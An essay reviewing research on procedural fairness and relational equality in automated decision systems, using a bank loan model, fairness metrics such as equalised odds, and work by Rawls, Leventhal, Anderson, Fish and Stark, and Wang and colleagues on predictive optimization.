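# Fair procedure and equal standing in automated decisions, and how technical design settles them in advance

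## How automated decisions are built and what makes a procedure fair

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that the decision is based on. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, employers to screen job applicants, and welfare agencies to check eligibility. Many American courts consult one before setting bail. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject.

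Most research on the fairness of automated decisions is about outcome fairness, which compares results across groups. For example, it might compare how often a bank rejects Black and white applicants, or how often it rejects people in each group who would have repaid the loan. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, whatever the result, including whether applicants can present their case and have mistakes corrected. Lawyers, philosophers and social psychologists studied such questions long before lenders used machine learning, and they still disagree about why the answers matter. Applying their work to software requires knowing roughly how the software turns an application into a decision.

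### From application form to decision

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, break a decision of this kind into a few parts, which a loan can illustrate. Suppose someone asks a bank for $10,000. The bank records her features, written x, such as her income, her years in her current job and the payments she has missed. The bank wants to predict the target variable, y, which is 1 if she repays and 0 if she defaults. Nobody knows y when she applies, but the bank has both x and y for earlier borrowers, and it uses those records to train a model that estimates the probability of repayment for a person with features x. That estimate is her score, s. Finally, the bank picks a threshold, c, and the decision, d, is to approve the loan if s is at least c and to refuse it otherwise.

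The bank sets the threshold c by comparing what it earns on a repaid loan with what it loses on a default. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. Its expected profit on a loan with score s is 1,000 × s − 4,000 × (1 − s) dollars, which is positive only when s is above 0.8. The bank therefore sets c at 0.8 and refuses an applicant who scores 0.77. If the score is accurate, 77 of every 100 applicants refused with that score would have repaid.

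The bank's files are also incomplete, because they show y only for people who got a loan. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid one, so if the model was wrong to reject our applicant, the files will never show it.

### Two measures that look only at results

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires it to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and also the same share of each group among people who would default. Here is a bank with 100 applicants from each of two groups (and with knowledge of everyone's y that no real bank has):

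| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among these | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among these | 10 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| All approvals | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The bank satisfies equalised odds exactly but misses demographic parity by ten points. It approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups, so the group with the larger share of repayers has a higher approval rate. When two groups repay at different rates, a bank can meet both measures only by approving repayers and defaulters equally often, and a score that produces that result carries no information about repayment.

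If the bank flipped a coin for each applicant, it would approve about half of the people in every row of the table and pass both tests. Few people would call that a good way to lend money, but neither measure can detect the problem, because both use only the decision, the eventual outcome and the person's group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". They don't use the features, the form of the model or the way it was derived. A bank that explained each refusal and reopened doubtful cases could have exactly the same table as a bank that did neither.

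The paper's own method for achieving equalised odds leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its decisions afterwards, using a different threshold for each group and, where necessary, some randomness. Two applicants from the same group with the same score may then get different answers by chance. That might be justified for the sake of equal error rates, but an applicant could reasonably want to know about it, and the table would not show it.

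Obliviousness has a practical defence, which is that outsiders can often get scores and outcomes but usually can't see the model or its training data. The best-known dispute in the field began this way in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica used public records to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race were rearrested. Both statements were true, but researchers then proved that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. (The bank above has the same problem, with 82% of its approved borrowers in group A repaying,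 against 67% in group B.) The dispute was important, but it was only about counts of results, and did not cover whether a defendant could see or challenge her answers to the questionnaire.

### Rawls's cake, trial and wager

Philosophers usually start with John Rawls, who distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice has a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and a procedure sure to meet it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake into equal shares, where the person who cuts takes the last slice and so has every reason to cut evenly. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if she committed the crime, but no set of rules gets that right every time. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard.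 If people place fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting division of the money is fair because the procedure was fair.

A loan decision most resembles the trial, since it has a right answer (lend to those who will repay) and a method that sometimes misses it. But a trial concerns something that has already happened, while a credit model predicts what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the accuracy of a prediction is more complicated: a score of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it behave as predicted, even if a particular person does not. Criminal law also supplies the standard for a trial, whereas the bank chose repayment as its own standard, along with the costs that put the threshold at 0.8. Someone who rejects that goal has no reason to be reassured by a model that serves it well, as Mitchell and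 colleagues argue about prediction-based decisions in general.

Rawls's cake example is less simple than he made it look. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, asks why people find it fair for the person who cuts the cake to choose last. A compass and some geometry would produce more equal slices, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The rule may get close enough to equal slices with reasonable effort. Or taking part may itself help make the procedure fair, so that the cutter has no complaint even if she ends up with the smaller piece.

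### Control over the process and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied participation experimentally in the 1970s. They classified ways of settling a dispute by how much control the parties keep. Decision control is the power to determine the outcome. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they defined process control as control over developing and selecting the information on which the decision will rest. Parties who bargain keep both kinds of control. With a mediator, they give up some control of the process but can still reject the result. In an adversarial trial, they hand the decision to a judge or jury but gather and present their own evidence. In what Thibaut and Walker called an autocratic procedure, an official both collects the evidence and decides.

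They described procedures like these to American students, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer", and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the adversarial one, according to *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research. People seemed willing to give up control of the decision as long as they could make their case. Researchers came to call this the voice effect, where voice means the chance to present one's own facts and arguments before a decision is final. Later studies repeated the finding in several European countries whose courts work differently. In one experiment that Sevier cites, however, Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial procedure, in which the court controls the evidence.

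Students' judgments of imaginary disputes are weak evidence by themselves, but there is also evidence from real cases. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to reduce the load on its courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a quick, informal and non-binding arbitration hearing. Cases took longer than before. Few of them had ever gone to trial, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which MacCoun reports fell from 92% of cases to 45%. Litigants on both sides ranked telling their side of the story above winning and saving money as a reason for wanting a hearing. In a later study of federal arbitration, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with their view of the procedure than with the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). That study is correlational, and people who are content with a result may remember the hearing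 more favourably. The New Jersey evidence is harder to explain this way, because people there accepted a slower process in order to be heard.

The loan applicant is at the autocratic end of this scale. She fills in the form, but the bank chose the questions, and if she missed three payments while she was in hospital, the form gives her nowhere to say so. Thibaut and Walker would not have condemned that outright, because they thought autocratic procedures were best for disputes about truth, where everybody gains from the correct answer, and adversarial procedures were best for conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lending involves both. An applicant who can't afford the repayments is better off if the bank finds out, but an applicant at 0.77 wants a loan that a bank with a threshold of 0.8 doesn't want to make. MacCoun doubts that the dichotomy holds up in practice,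 and in Sevier's experiments people placed legal disputes along a range. They saw a murder case about who the killer was as mostly about truth, and cases that turn on a judgment of someone's conduct as more about justice.

It is also unsettled which kind of procedure finds the truth. Sevier describes an experiment in which people acting as advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators passed on both favorable and unfavorable facts. In another experiment, the outcomes of similar earlier cases swayed decision makers in an inquisitorial procedure but not those who heard two opposing sides. The second result is awkward for credit scoring, because a credit model is built entirely from such outcomes. The experimenters called the effect a bias, though a statistician might regard the earlier outcomes as evidence.

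### The group-value model

Thibaut and Walker thought people want a voice mainly because it gives them influence, since a person who controls the evidence has a better chance of a good result. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation, the group-value model, in which people use a procedure to judge where they stand in the group or society that runs it. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) write in *Procedural Context and Culture* that people see a procedure as fair if it conveys, openly or symbolically, that they are full members and won't end up excluded or in second-class status. Smith (1998) writes that biased or rude treatment signals to people that they are marginal.

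People judge a procedure's fairness mostly by whether the authority means well and is willing to consider their needs (trust in benevolence), whether it treats them with the dignity due to a full member (status recognition), and whether it decides on an open and accurate assessment of the facts (neutrality). Lind and colleagues tested whether these three judgments explain the voice effect. They asked 729 students in California, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute and rate how it went, and in a second study had American and Japanese students rate ways of resolving a hypothetical one. If voice mattered only because it influences the result, it should still have predicted perceived fairness after the researchers controlled for the three judgments. In both studies, they report, the three judgments appeared to account for the effect. Their caution is warranted because the analysis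 relies on correlations among questionnaire answers. Trust in benevolence mattered more when a third party was in charge than when two people resolved the dispute themselves, and in the second study status recognition mattered more to the Americans than to the Japanese.

Of the three judgments in the model, neutrality is the only one that software might plausibly earn in an automated loan decision. A probability estimate has no intentions toward the applicant, so any basis for trust and respect has to come from how the bank explains, listens and responds. These findings come from disputes between people, and researchers have since run experiments to see how far they apply to automated decisions.

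### Leventhal's six criteria and the loan

In 1976 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge procedures, and they have become the standard checklist. A procedure should apply in the same way to different people and at different times (consistency). It should keep out the decider's self-interest and prejudices (bias suppression), rest on good information (accuracy), and include a way to reverse mistakes (correctability). It should also reflect the concerns and values of the people it affects (representativeness) and be compatible with basic moral standards (ethicality). Research on software has adopted the list. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, draws on Leventhal to explain procedural fairness.

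The bank's model does best on consistency. Give it the same features on Monday and on Friday and it returns the same score, which is more than anyone can promise of a tired loan officer. (The bank can spoil this by retraining the model in between, or by randomising near the threshold.)

The model meets the bias suppression criterion perhaps halfway. Personal grudges and family ties don't affect its decisions, but the bank's interest in profit is built into the threshold, and old prejudices can survive in the data. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically did much of their borrowing and repaying informally. Files that count only formal bank loans make these borrowers look less reliable than they are. Removing group membership from x doesn't fix this, because a model can often reconstruct it from other features.

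The bank can measure how accurately its scores predict repayment across thousands of borrowers, at least among people it lent to, but that doesn't show whether this applicant's file is accurate. If a clerk entered someone else's default under her name, the model will use it to score her, and only a person who checks the file against what happened can find the error.

A model cannot provide correctability on its own. If it refuses a loan applicant, running it again on the same file will produce the same refusal. Somebody has to receive the applicant's objection, look into it and have the authority to change the answer. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) quotes Leventhal's reason for this rule, which is that even competent people who mean well make mistakes. That reason applies equally to software. The paper also applies Thibaut and Walker's scheme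 to algorithms, broadening it slightly. Its term "outcome control" includes the power to appeal against a decision or modify it afterwards, whereas "decision control" in the original scheme meant the power to dictate the outcome. The broader definition suits loans better, since no bank will let applicants decide their own applications.

Representativeness depends on who chose y, x and c, and whether anyone asked borrowers about them. Inspecting the finished model won't reveal that. Ethicality is a mixed case, because people have to make the moral judgment but can then write it into the system. For example, American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, even though an old bankruptcy may still help to predict default. The rule expresses a view about how long a failure should count against someone, and a model can follow it.

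So the model can meet one criterion more or less alone, two in part, and the remaining three only with the support of an institution. Human loan officers don't automatically do better, since they can be inconsistent, prejudiced and unwilling to hear appeals. But Leventhal also listed seven parts of a procedure to which the criteria apply: the choice of decision makers, the ground rules, the gathering of information, the structure of the decision, appeals, safeguards, and ways of changing the procedure itself. A credit model covers only the structure of the decision and some of the gathering of information. A bank that replaces its officers with a model and thinks only about the model may drop the other parts without deciding to.

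### Two reasons to want a fair procedure

Suppose the bank adds an appeal. The appeal will catch some mistakes, such as the misfiled default, and fair procedure has instrumental value when it improves decisions in this way. It also has intrinsic value if the bank owes the applicant a hearing whether or not the hearing changes anything. American lawyers draw the same distinction about the constitutional right to due process.

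The second reason is easily confused with a fact about psychology. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, contrast two explanations of why the public values fair procedure in court: people connect it with truth and just results, or it carries messages of status and inclusion. Both explanations concern what people value and don't establish what anyone owes them. MacCoun warns that this gap can be abused. If being heard makes people accept bad outcomes, an institution can offer a pleasant hearing instead of a decent result. For example, a bank could add a comment box to its form and discard the comments, and complaints might well fall.

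Solum tries to argue for the intrinsic reason without relying on how anyone feels. His "hard question" is why a person who has good grounds to believe a judgment against her is wrong should regard it as binding. She should, he argues, because she had a real right to take part in the process that produced it. He reaches this answer by elimination. The judgment's accuracy can't be the reason, since she has grounds to doubt it, and neither can her satisfaction, since feeling content with a decision doesn't make it legitimate. He compares this to legislation, where good laws from a benevolent dictator are still illegitimate even if the citizens would have voted for every one of them.

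Solum has two replies to the natural objection that people would agree in advance to whichever procedure makes the fewest mistakes overall, and should then accept its occasional errors. First, the procedure with the best overall record may do badly on some type of case, and a person with that type of case would have had no reason to agree to it. Second, people bargaining in advance might well demand more than accuracy, including a right to be heard. But he doesn't conclude that participation is enough. A trial in which everyone speaks at length can still go wrong if a crucial fact never comes up, so his own principles cover accuracy and cost as well as participation.

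The argument concerns civil courts, whose judgments bind the people before them. A bank's refusal to lend does not bind the applicant, who can try another bank, so the case for a right to be heard is weaker for the applicant than for someone whose benefits an agency has stopped or whom a judge has kept in jail. The difference is smaller if every bank in town buys the same score, because another bank is then more likely to refuse as well.

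A model that never made a mistake about repayment would show the difference between the two reasons. An appeal on that point could never improve a decision, so there would be no instrumental reason to hear one. Anyone who thinks the bank should still have to give the applicant its reasons and answer any objections must be relying on something besides better decisions. One possible basis is relational equality, the ideal that people relate to one another as equals, without domination or inferior status.

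## What it means to be treated as an equal by a decision system

The present form of relational equality came largely from a debate about luck. By the 1990s many philosophers held that justice should compensate people for bad luck they did not choose, such as a disability or a lack of marketable talent, and otherwise let them live with the results of their choices. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) called this view luck egalitarianism and argued that it fails to show everyone equal respect.

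A benefits agency that followed the view strictly would turn away a claimant whose poverty was her own fault and pay another because she was less talented than her neighbours. To tell the two apart, it would have to investigate how each had lived. Anderson objects to abandoning the first, pitying the second and prying into the lives of both. In her account, the aim of equality is to end oppression and create a community whose members "stand in relations of equality to others". She cites political movements in which gay and lesbian people wanted to appear in public without shame or fear of violence, and disabled people wanted public spaces they could use and an end to stereotypes of them as incompetent. Extra income would not have met either group's demands. Material goods still matter to Anderson, because nobody can live as a free and equal citizen without some of them.

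The political theorist Iris Marion Young criticised the focus on distribution in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), using the concepts of oppression and domination. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies both concepts to data-driven systems. For Young, oppression consists of institutional processes that keep some groups from developing their skills in settings that others recognise, or from expressing their experience where others can listen. It can take the form of exploitation, powerlessness, marginalisation, violence or cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone. Naudts gives the example of airport scanners that wrongly flag trans travellers as security threats because the designers assumed a narrow definition of the human body. Domination exists when some people can interfere arbitrarily in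 the choices of others, whether or not they ever do so.

An equal distribution can coexist with domination. Suppose two welfare agencies pay the same people the same amounts every month. One must give reasons before it cuts a payment and must hear the claimant's answer. The other may cut any payment at any time, but so far hasn't. An auditor comparing payments across groups would find no difference between the agencies. But the second agency's claimants depend on its goodwill and had no part in deciding to give it this power. If its discretion covers every group, it dominates them all equally.

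A group can also have inferior status even when benefits are distributed fairly. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, distinguishes allocative harms, such as being denied a loan, from representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. Equal opportunity explains what is wrong with the loan denial. Kong argues that relational equality, unlike equal opportunity, can explain why it is wrong for a system to reinforce a hierarchy of superior and inferior groups.

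### Lending in an unjust society

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff are buying up the housing. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she finds that other landlords are doing the same. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies an equal-opportunity measure. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. The algorithm is fair by that measure, but the conditions that priced her out of her home remain.

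Young called this kind of harm structural injustice. It arises from the normal operation of markets and institutions, often without a single culprit. A defender of outcome fairness could answer that Mandy's problem is still about how housing is distributed. Kasirzadeh's criticism would still hold, because it is aimed at judging a system only by "local" distribution, meaning how the system shares out its own loans or scores. The story is therefore better evidence against narrow measures than against distributive justice as a whole.

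Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, make the bolder claim that an accurate and consistent lending model can be procedurally unjust. They start from the old rule that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, then describe four mortgage applicants. A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she had no affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a neighbourhood that lenders historically refused to serve, with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. D is just as risky a borrower but has not suffered comparable injustice. If the model gives all four the score of 0.77 from the earlier example, the bank refuses them all.

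The bank seems to have followed the rule. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that the cases differ morally, because unjust conditions help explain why A, B and C are poor risks. The model does not capture this difference because the same conditions produce both its inputs (the postcode, the employment gaps) and the defaults it predicts. Its predictions stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that designers should account for the effects of structural injustice and that users should examine the scores critically before acting on them.

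It is harder to say what the bank should then do for A. A loan she can't repay may leave her worse off, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing the algorithm. Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's. To treat A differently from D, the bank has to find out why each is a poor risk, which is close to the prying that Anderson condemned. It could limit the inquiry to neighbourhoods and childcare and avoid judging anyone's character, but D might still conclude that the bank blames her for her position.

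### Who owes whom a reason

Young's definition of oppression includes having no chance to speak where others can listen. Naudts points out that collecting more data about people does not give them this chance. A welfare claimant may have to disclose the details of her private life to get help and still have no way to object to how the agency has categorized her. Following Young, Naudts describes listening as a willingness to be persuaded, even by someone who is angry or puts the case badly. An appeal form that accepts only tidy, documented claims would fail many of the people who most need it.

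Anderson writes that two people are equals if both accept a duty to justify what they do "by principles acceptable to the other" (quoted in Fish and Stark 2022, *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*). Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Weapons of Moral Construction?*, similarly make an equal right to justification one component of fairness in algorithmic decisions, alongside fair equality of opportunity and fair equality of relationship. In this sense, a person has standing if others owe them reasons and must answer their objections.

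A bank that tells an applicant "Your score was below 0.8" gives a true reason, but whether that reason is good enough depends on why the bank owes the applicant one. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine the possible grounds for owing an explanation to people whose judges use AI, such as a tool in Sweden that predicts whether inmates will reoffend. They ask whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output, or whether a plausible approximation is enough. They also ask whether courts should prefer simpler models that people can interpret directly, even if those models are less accurate.

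On the utilitarian view, an explanation has to be worth its cost. The legal scholar Richard Posner held that procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Suppose explaining a score costs a court $200, and explanations prevent one $10,000 mistake in every 100 cases. The court would spend $20,000 to save $10,000, so on this view it should not explain scores, except perhaps in cases that set a precedent, where a mistake costs more.

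Rights-based theories don't allow that trade so easily. Ronald Dworkin argued that someone with the law on her side is entitled to win even if society as a whole loses by it. She should therefore get the explanations she needs to expose errors. An explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its score is of little use to her, because she could use her whole appeal to attack a factor that barely affected it. (Dworkin did not think that anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and thought how much to spend should be decided democratically.) A second rights-based theory appeals to dignity. A litigant is a reasoning person, so the court should let her take part in reasoning about her own case. On this theory, a plausible approximation of how the system decided may be enough, since human judges give reasons without disclosing the moods or upbringing that may have influenced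 them, and litigants can still argue with those reasons.

The relational ground rests on the idea that people depend on others and that their sense of their own worth depends partly on how institutions treat them. It requires an explanation that the particular litigant can understand, whatever her education, and an official who listens even when her words can't change the result. But the version that Metikoš and van Domselaar start from requires only that people feel the authorities care about them and want to be fair, so a friendly but false explanation could satisfy it. The two authors reject this result and also require that explanations be faithful and that challenges have a real chance of working, even if this somewhat reduces accuracy.

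Their main argument for the addition is that litigants deserve a correct verdict, which is closer to Dworkin's justification than to a relational one. They could also have made the relational argument that an official who calms a litigant with a false account of her case is managing her, and people don't treat their equals that way.

### A hiring game

Fish and Stark use a small mathematical model to try to show that existing fairness measures miss unequal standing. A firm and a job candidate can produce one unit of surplus by working together. The firm also needs a worker and the candidate needs a job, and each loses one unit if that need goes unmet. The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, she receives w − 1 and the firm receives 2 − w. She breaks even at a wage of 1 and the firm at 2, and a wage of 1.5 splits the surplus evenly. If she refuses, both go to the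 market, where she earns some other wage and the firm pays some other price to fill the job.

Both players know the rules and the payoffs, but they learn what the market would have done only if she refuses. Fish and Stark look for self-confirming equilibria, in which both players do the best they can given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but can be completely wrong about things that never happen.

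Suppose the market wage is really 1.5, both for the candidate and for a replacement. The firm and the candidate both believe she could get only 0.5 elsewhere, while the firm correctly expects a replacement to cost 1.5. It offers 0.5, the least it thinks she will take, and she accepts because she expects nothing better. Neither tests the belief, so neither learns that it is wrong. The table compares this with two equilibria in which both players know the market wage.

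| What both believe she could earn elsewhere | Firm's offer | Her response | Her payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 | Accepts | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 0.5 | Refuses and earns 1.5 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 1.5 | Accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row the firm loses nothing by making a low offer, because it pays 1.5 either way. Its strategy is therefore the same in the first two rows, even though the candidate can walk away from a bad offer in one and believes she can't in the other. An auditor who examined only the firm's offers could not tell the two rows apart.

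Fish and Stark call an equilibrium blatantly unfair to a player who receives zero or less when another equilibrium would give both players a positive payoff. The first row meets this definition. A firm that offers 0.5 to every candidate satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, for much the same reason that the coin-flipping bank did. It also treats similar people similarly, and changing a candidate's race would not change her offer. The firm is not acting on prejudice, nor is it using group membership to predict productivity, since all candidates are equally productive. Fish and Stark prove more generally that in any two-player game of this type with a blatantly unfair equilibrium, a blatantly unfair strategy can meet most of these tests. They also point out that if every firm underrates a candidate, she will have no better offer, so the mistaken belief becomes true.

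The result is a strong objection to measures that compare groups using only the decision rule. It is weaker evidence that looking at distribution misses what matters, because the candidate's final payoff differs between the first two rows. Fish and Stark acknowledge that their definition depends on payoffs, and that a rule maximising the smaller share of the surplus would have forced an even split. A sharper test of the relational view would hold payoffs fixed and change only how the firm treats the candidate. The second and third rows come close. Both players finish with 0.5 in each, but in the second the firm has offered a wage that would leave the candidate with a loss. Under the definition, nothing is wrong with either. Relational egalitarians ought to care whether a degrading offer matters to someone who can safely refuse it, but this game doesn't show whether it does.

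### Standing as one more thing to share out

A distributive egalitarian can accept most of this and restate it in terms of distribution. If domination is bad because it damages people's freedom and self-respect, then freedom and self-respect can count among the goods that a just society distributes fairly. Relational egalitarians seem to need a distributive rule anyway, since they have to decide whether everyone should be equally free from domination or only free enough.

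The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives two replies. One is that it is artificial to talk of distributing amounts of non-domination, because it matters that some people dominate as well as that others are dominated. The other is that a relationship can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off. When care-home staff talk to an old woman as if she were a child, they wrong her even if she can't recognise the disrespect and it does her no harm.

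Both replies are persuasive about what is wrong, but neither helps an agency that has refused 500 claimants and has staff for 100 hearings decide whom to hear. The ideal of equal relations doesn't settle whether to choose by lottery, by how much each claimant stands to lose, or by how likely a mistake is. The rival view is more definite. Richard Arneson's reply to Anderson, *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), describes the luck egalitarian as wanting to remove the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. A wrong refusal is bad luck of that kind, so the hearings should presumably go where they will undo the most of it. Kong combines the two ideals, as a number of recent philosophers do, and that seems the most defensible position for decision systems. Relational equality explains why the agency owes refused claimants a hearing, but the agency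 still needs a distributive principle when it can't hear them all.

### Turning the ideal into a design

Critics also doubt that engineers can work out what to build from the instruction to "treat people as equals". Metikoš and van Domselaar report the same complaint about dignity, and Fish and Stark concede that relational equality is hard to define formally.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang argues that courts using pretrial risk scores, such as those from COMPAS, should lower them for Black defendants. The argument draws on Anderson's theory that people need certain basic capabilities to relate to others as equals. Zhang argues that in an unjust society, detention damages those capabilities more in Black communities than in white ones. On this view, equal accuracy across races is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Zhang also cites a 2013 finding by the Laura and John Arnold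 Foundation that detaining low- and moderate-risk defendants, even for a few days, was associated with more new crime in later years. This is a correlation, but if detention causes some of that crime, a tool that predicts only behaviour before trial gives a poor picture of public safety.

Zhang's proposal is concrete, but another relational egalitarian could reject it. If courts adjust a score by race, the adjustment might itself mark Black defendants as a group that needs special allowance, which is close to what Anderson disliked about pity. Zhang allows that abolishing pretrial detention may be fairer still. The relational ideal yields definite instructions only with a detailed account of the society in question, and people will disagree about that account.

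Outcome fairness has a similar difficulty, which its formulas make harder to see. Kong describes how three readings of equal opportunity lead to three measures. If similarly qualified people should have similar chances now, the measure is calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. If decision makers should discount disadvantages caused by past injustice, the measure is equal error rates. If society should let equally able and ambitious people succeed equally often, the measure is demographic parity. An engineer can calculate any of them exactly, but has to choose among them on moral grounds no more precise than Anderson's.

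### The patient who needs the right answer

If a hospital's system wrongly refuses a patient an operation, she may not care much whether the refusal was respectful. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach acknowledge that people often give more weight to just outcomes than to just procedures, and Metikoš and van Domselaar take seriously the charge of "procedural fetishism", meaning attention to process for its own sake while errors continue.

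Respect and accuracy sometimes go together, as is often argued, because a patient who understands the reason for a refusal can point out what is wrong with it. But they conflict when appeals correct too few mistakes. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, an opaque model wrongly refuses 50 and gives them no usable reasons, while a simpler model wrongly refuses 80 but lets them see why and appeal. The simpler model leaves fewer patients wrongly refused only if appeals correct more than 30 of its 80 mistakes. If they correct 20, ten more patients go without an operation they should have had than with the opaque model.

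Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that effective challenges could make up for a loss of accuracy, but they offer no measurements and note that many litigants lack the time, money or knowledge to challenge a system well. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that interpretable models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, so there may be no loss to make up for. Where accuracy is lost, it is hard to see why the extra ten patients should accept that for the sake of everyone's standing.

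Medicine also exposes a limit in the theory. If society owes people health care so that they can live as equals, it is unclear what it owes a dying patient whom no treatment will restore to an equal place in public life. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of course notes on Anderson, raises this problem and suggests that she should accept humanitarian reasons unrelated to equality. That seems right, and it means that a hospital could treat all its patients as equals and still fail some of them badly.

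### Human officials

Caseworkers can be arbitrary too. They can take a dislike to a claimant, lose her file or invent a reason for a decision afterwards, and she may never find out. A published rule that software applies identically to everyone could free her from having to please them. If domination means exposure to arbitrary interference, automation might sometimes reduce it.

One reply, suggested by Naudts's account, is that automation moves the discretion to other people. Whoever chooses the data, categories and threshold has power over every claimant at once and, unless strong legal limits prevent it, can change the rules without asking any of them. Automation also makes a classification easy to store, share and reuse, so a bad label can follow a person from one institution to the next. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that the harm tends to fall on people with few means to fight back,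 and point to the Dutch childcare benefits, British Post Office and Australian Robodebt scandals.

These cases show how much damage an institution can do with software, but they don't establish that officials without it would have behaved better. The Post Office's software was an ordinary accounting system, and people chose to prosecute branch managers based on its figures and to disbelieve their denials. The relational standard therefore has to apply to the whole arrangement, whether a clerk or a model produces the answer. A claimant is better off under a model than under a capricious clerk if someone who can change the result must answer her objections and the people who wrote the model's rules are held accountable for them.

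## How the problem is framed before any model is trained

The people who write a model's rules settle some of the most important questions before the model exists. They decide to treat the decision as a prediction problem, choose what to predict, and find a recorded number to stand in for it. Researchers call this work problem formulation. A loan applicant may be able to appeal a mistake in her file, but she will seldom hear about the earlier choices that determined how the file would be used.

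### Decisions that become predictions

A college could use a computer to choose its students in several ways. It could program a rule that admits anyone with a high enough test score and one extracurricular activity. It could train a model to imitate its admissions officers' past decisions. Or it could predict each applicant's grades at the end of the first year and admit those with the highest predictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this last method "predictive optimization". The term covers any system that uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. It excludes the other two methods because the programmed rule involves no machine learning and the imitation model predicts what an officer would have decided, not how the student will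 do.

Wang and colleagues looked for real examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages. Their sources included the New York Times's top 100 search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine learning conference, and competitions and datasets on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. They found 47 possible examples and picked eight that were still in use, documented well enough to study, and notable for how widespread they were and how much they mattered to people's lives.

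| System | What the user cares about | What the system predicts | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court | Release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whom to interview or hire |
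| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, e.g. enrolment until next autumn | Whom to offer help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Who enters a special care programme |
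| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or policy lapse | Whether to offer a policy, and at what price |

(The Facebook system fits the definition loosely, since its target is an assessment of risk and not a later event.)

Wang and colleagues make seven objections to such systems and argue that better engineering can't remove them. First, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may both be likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving away, but tutoring will help only the first. Decisions can also change the outcome, as when a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. Second, the target may not measure what the decision maker cares about. Courts worry about crime, for example, but their tools predict arrests.

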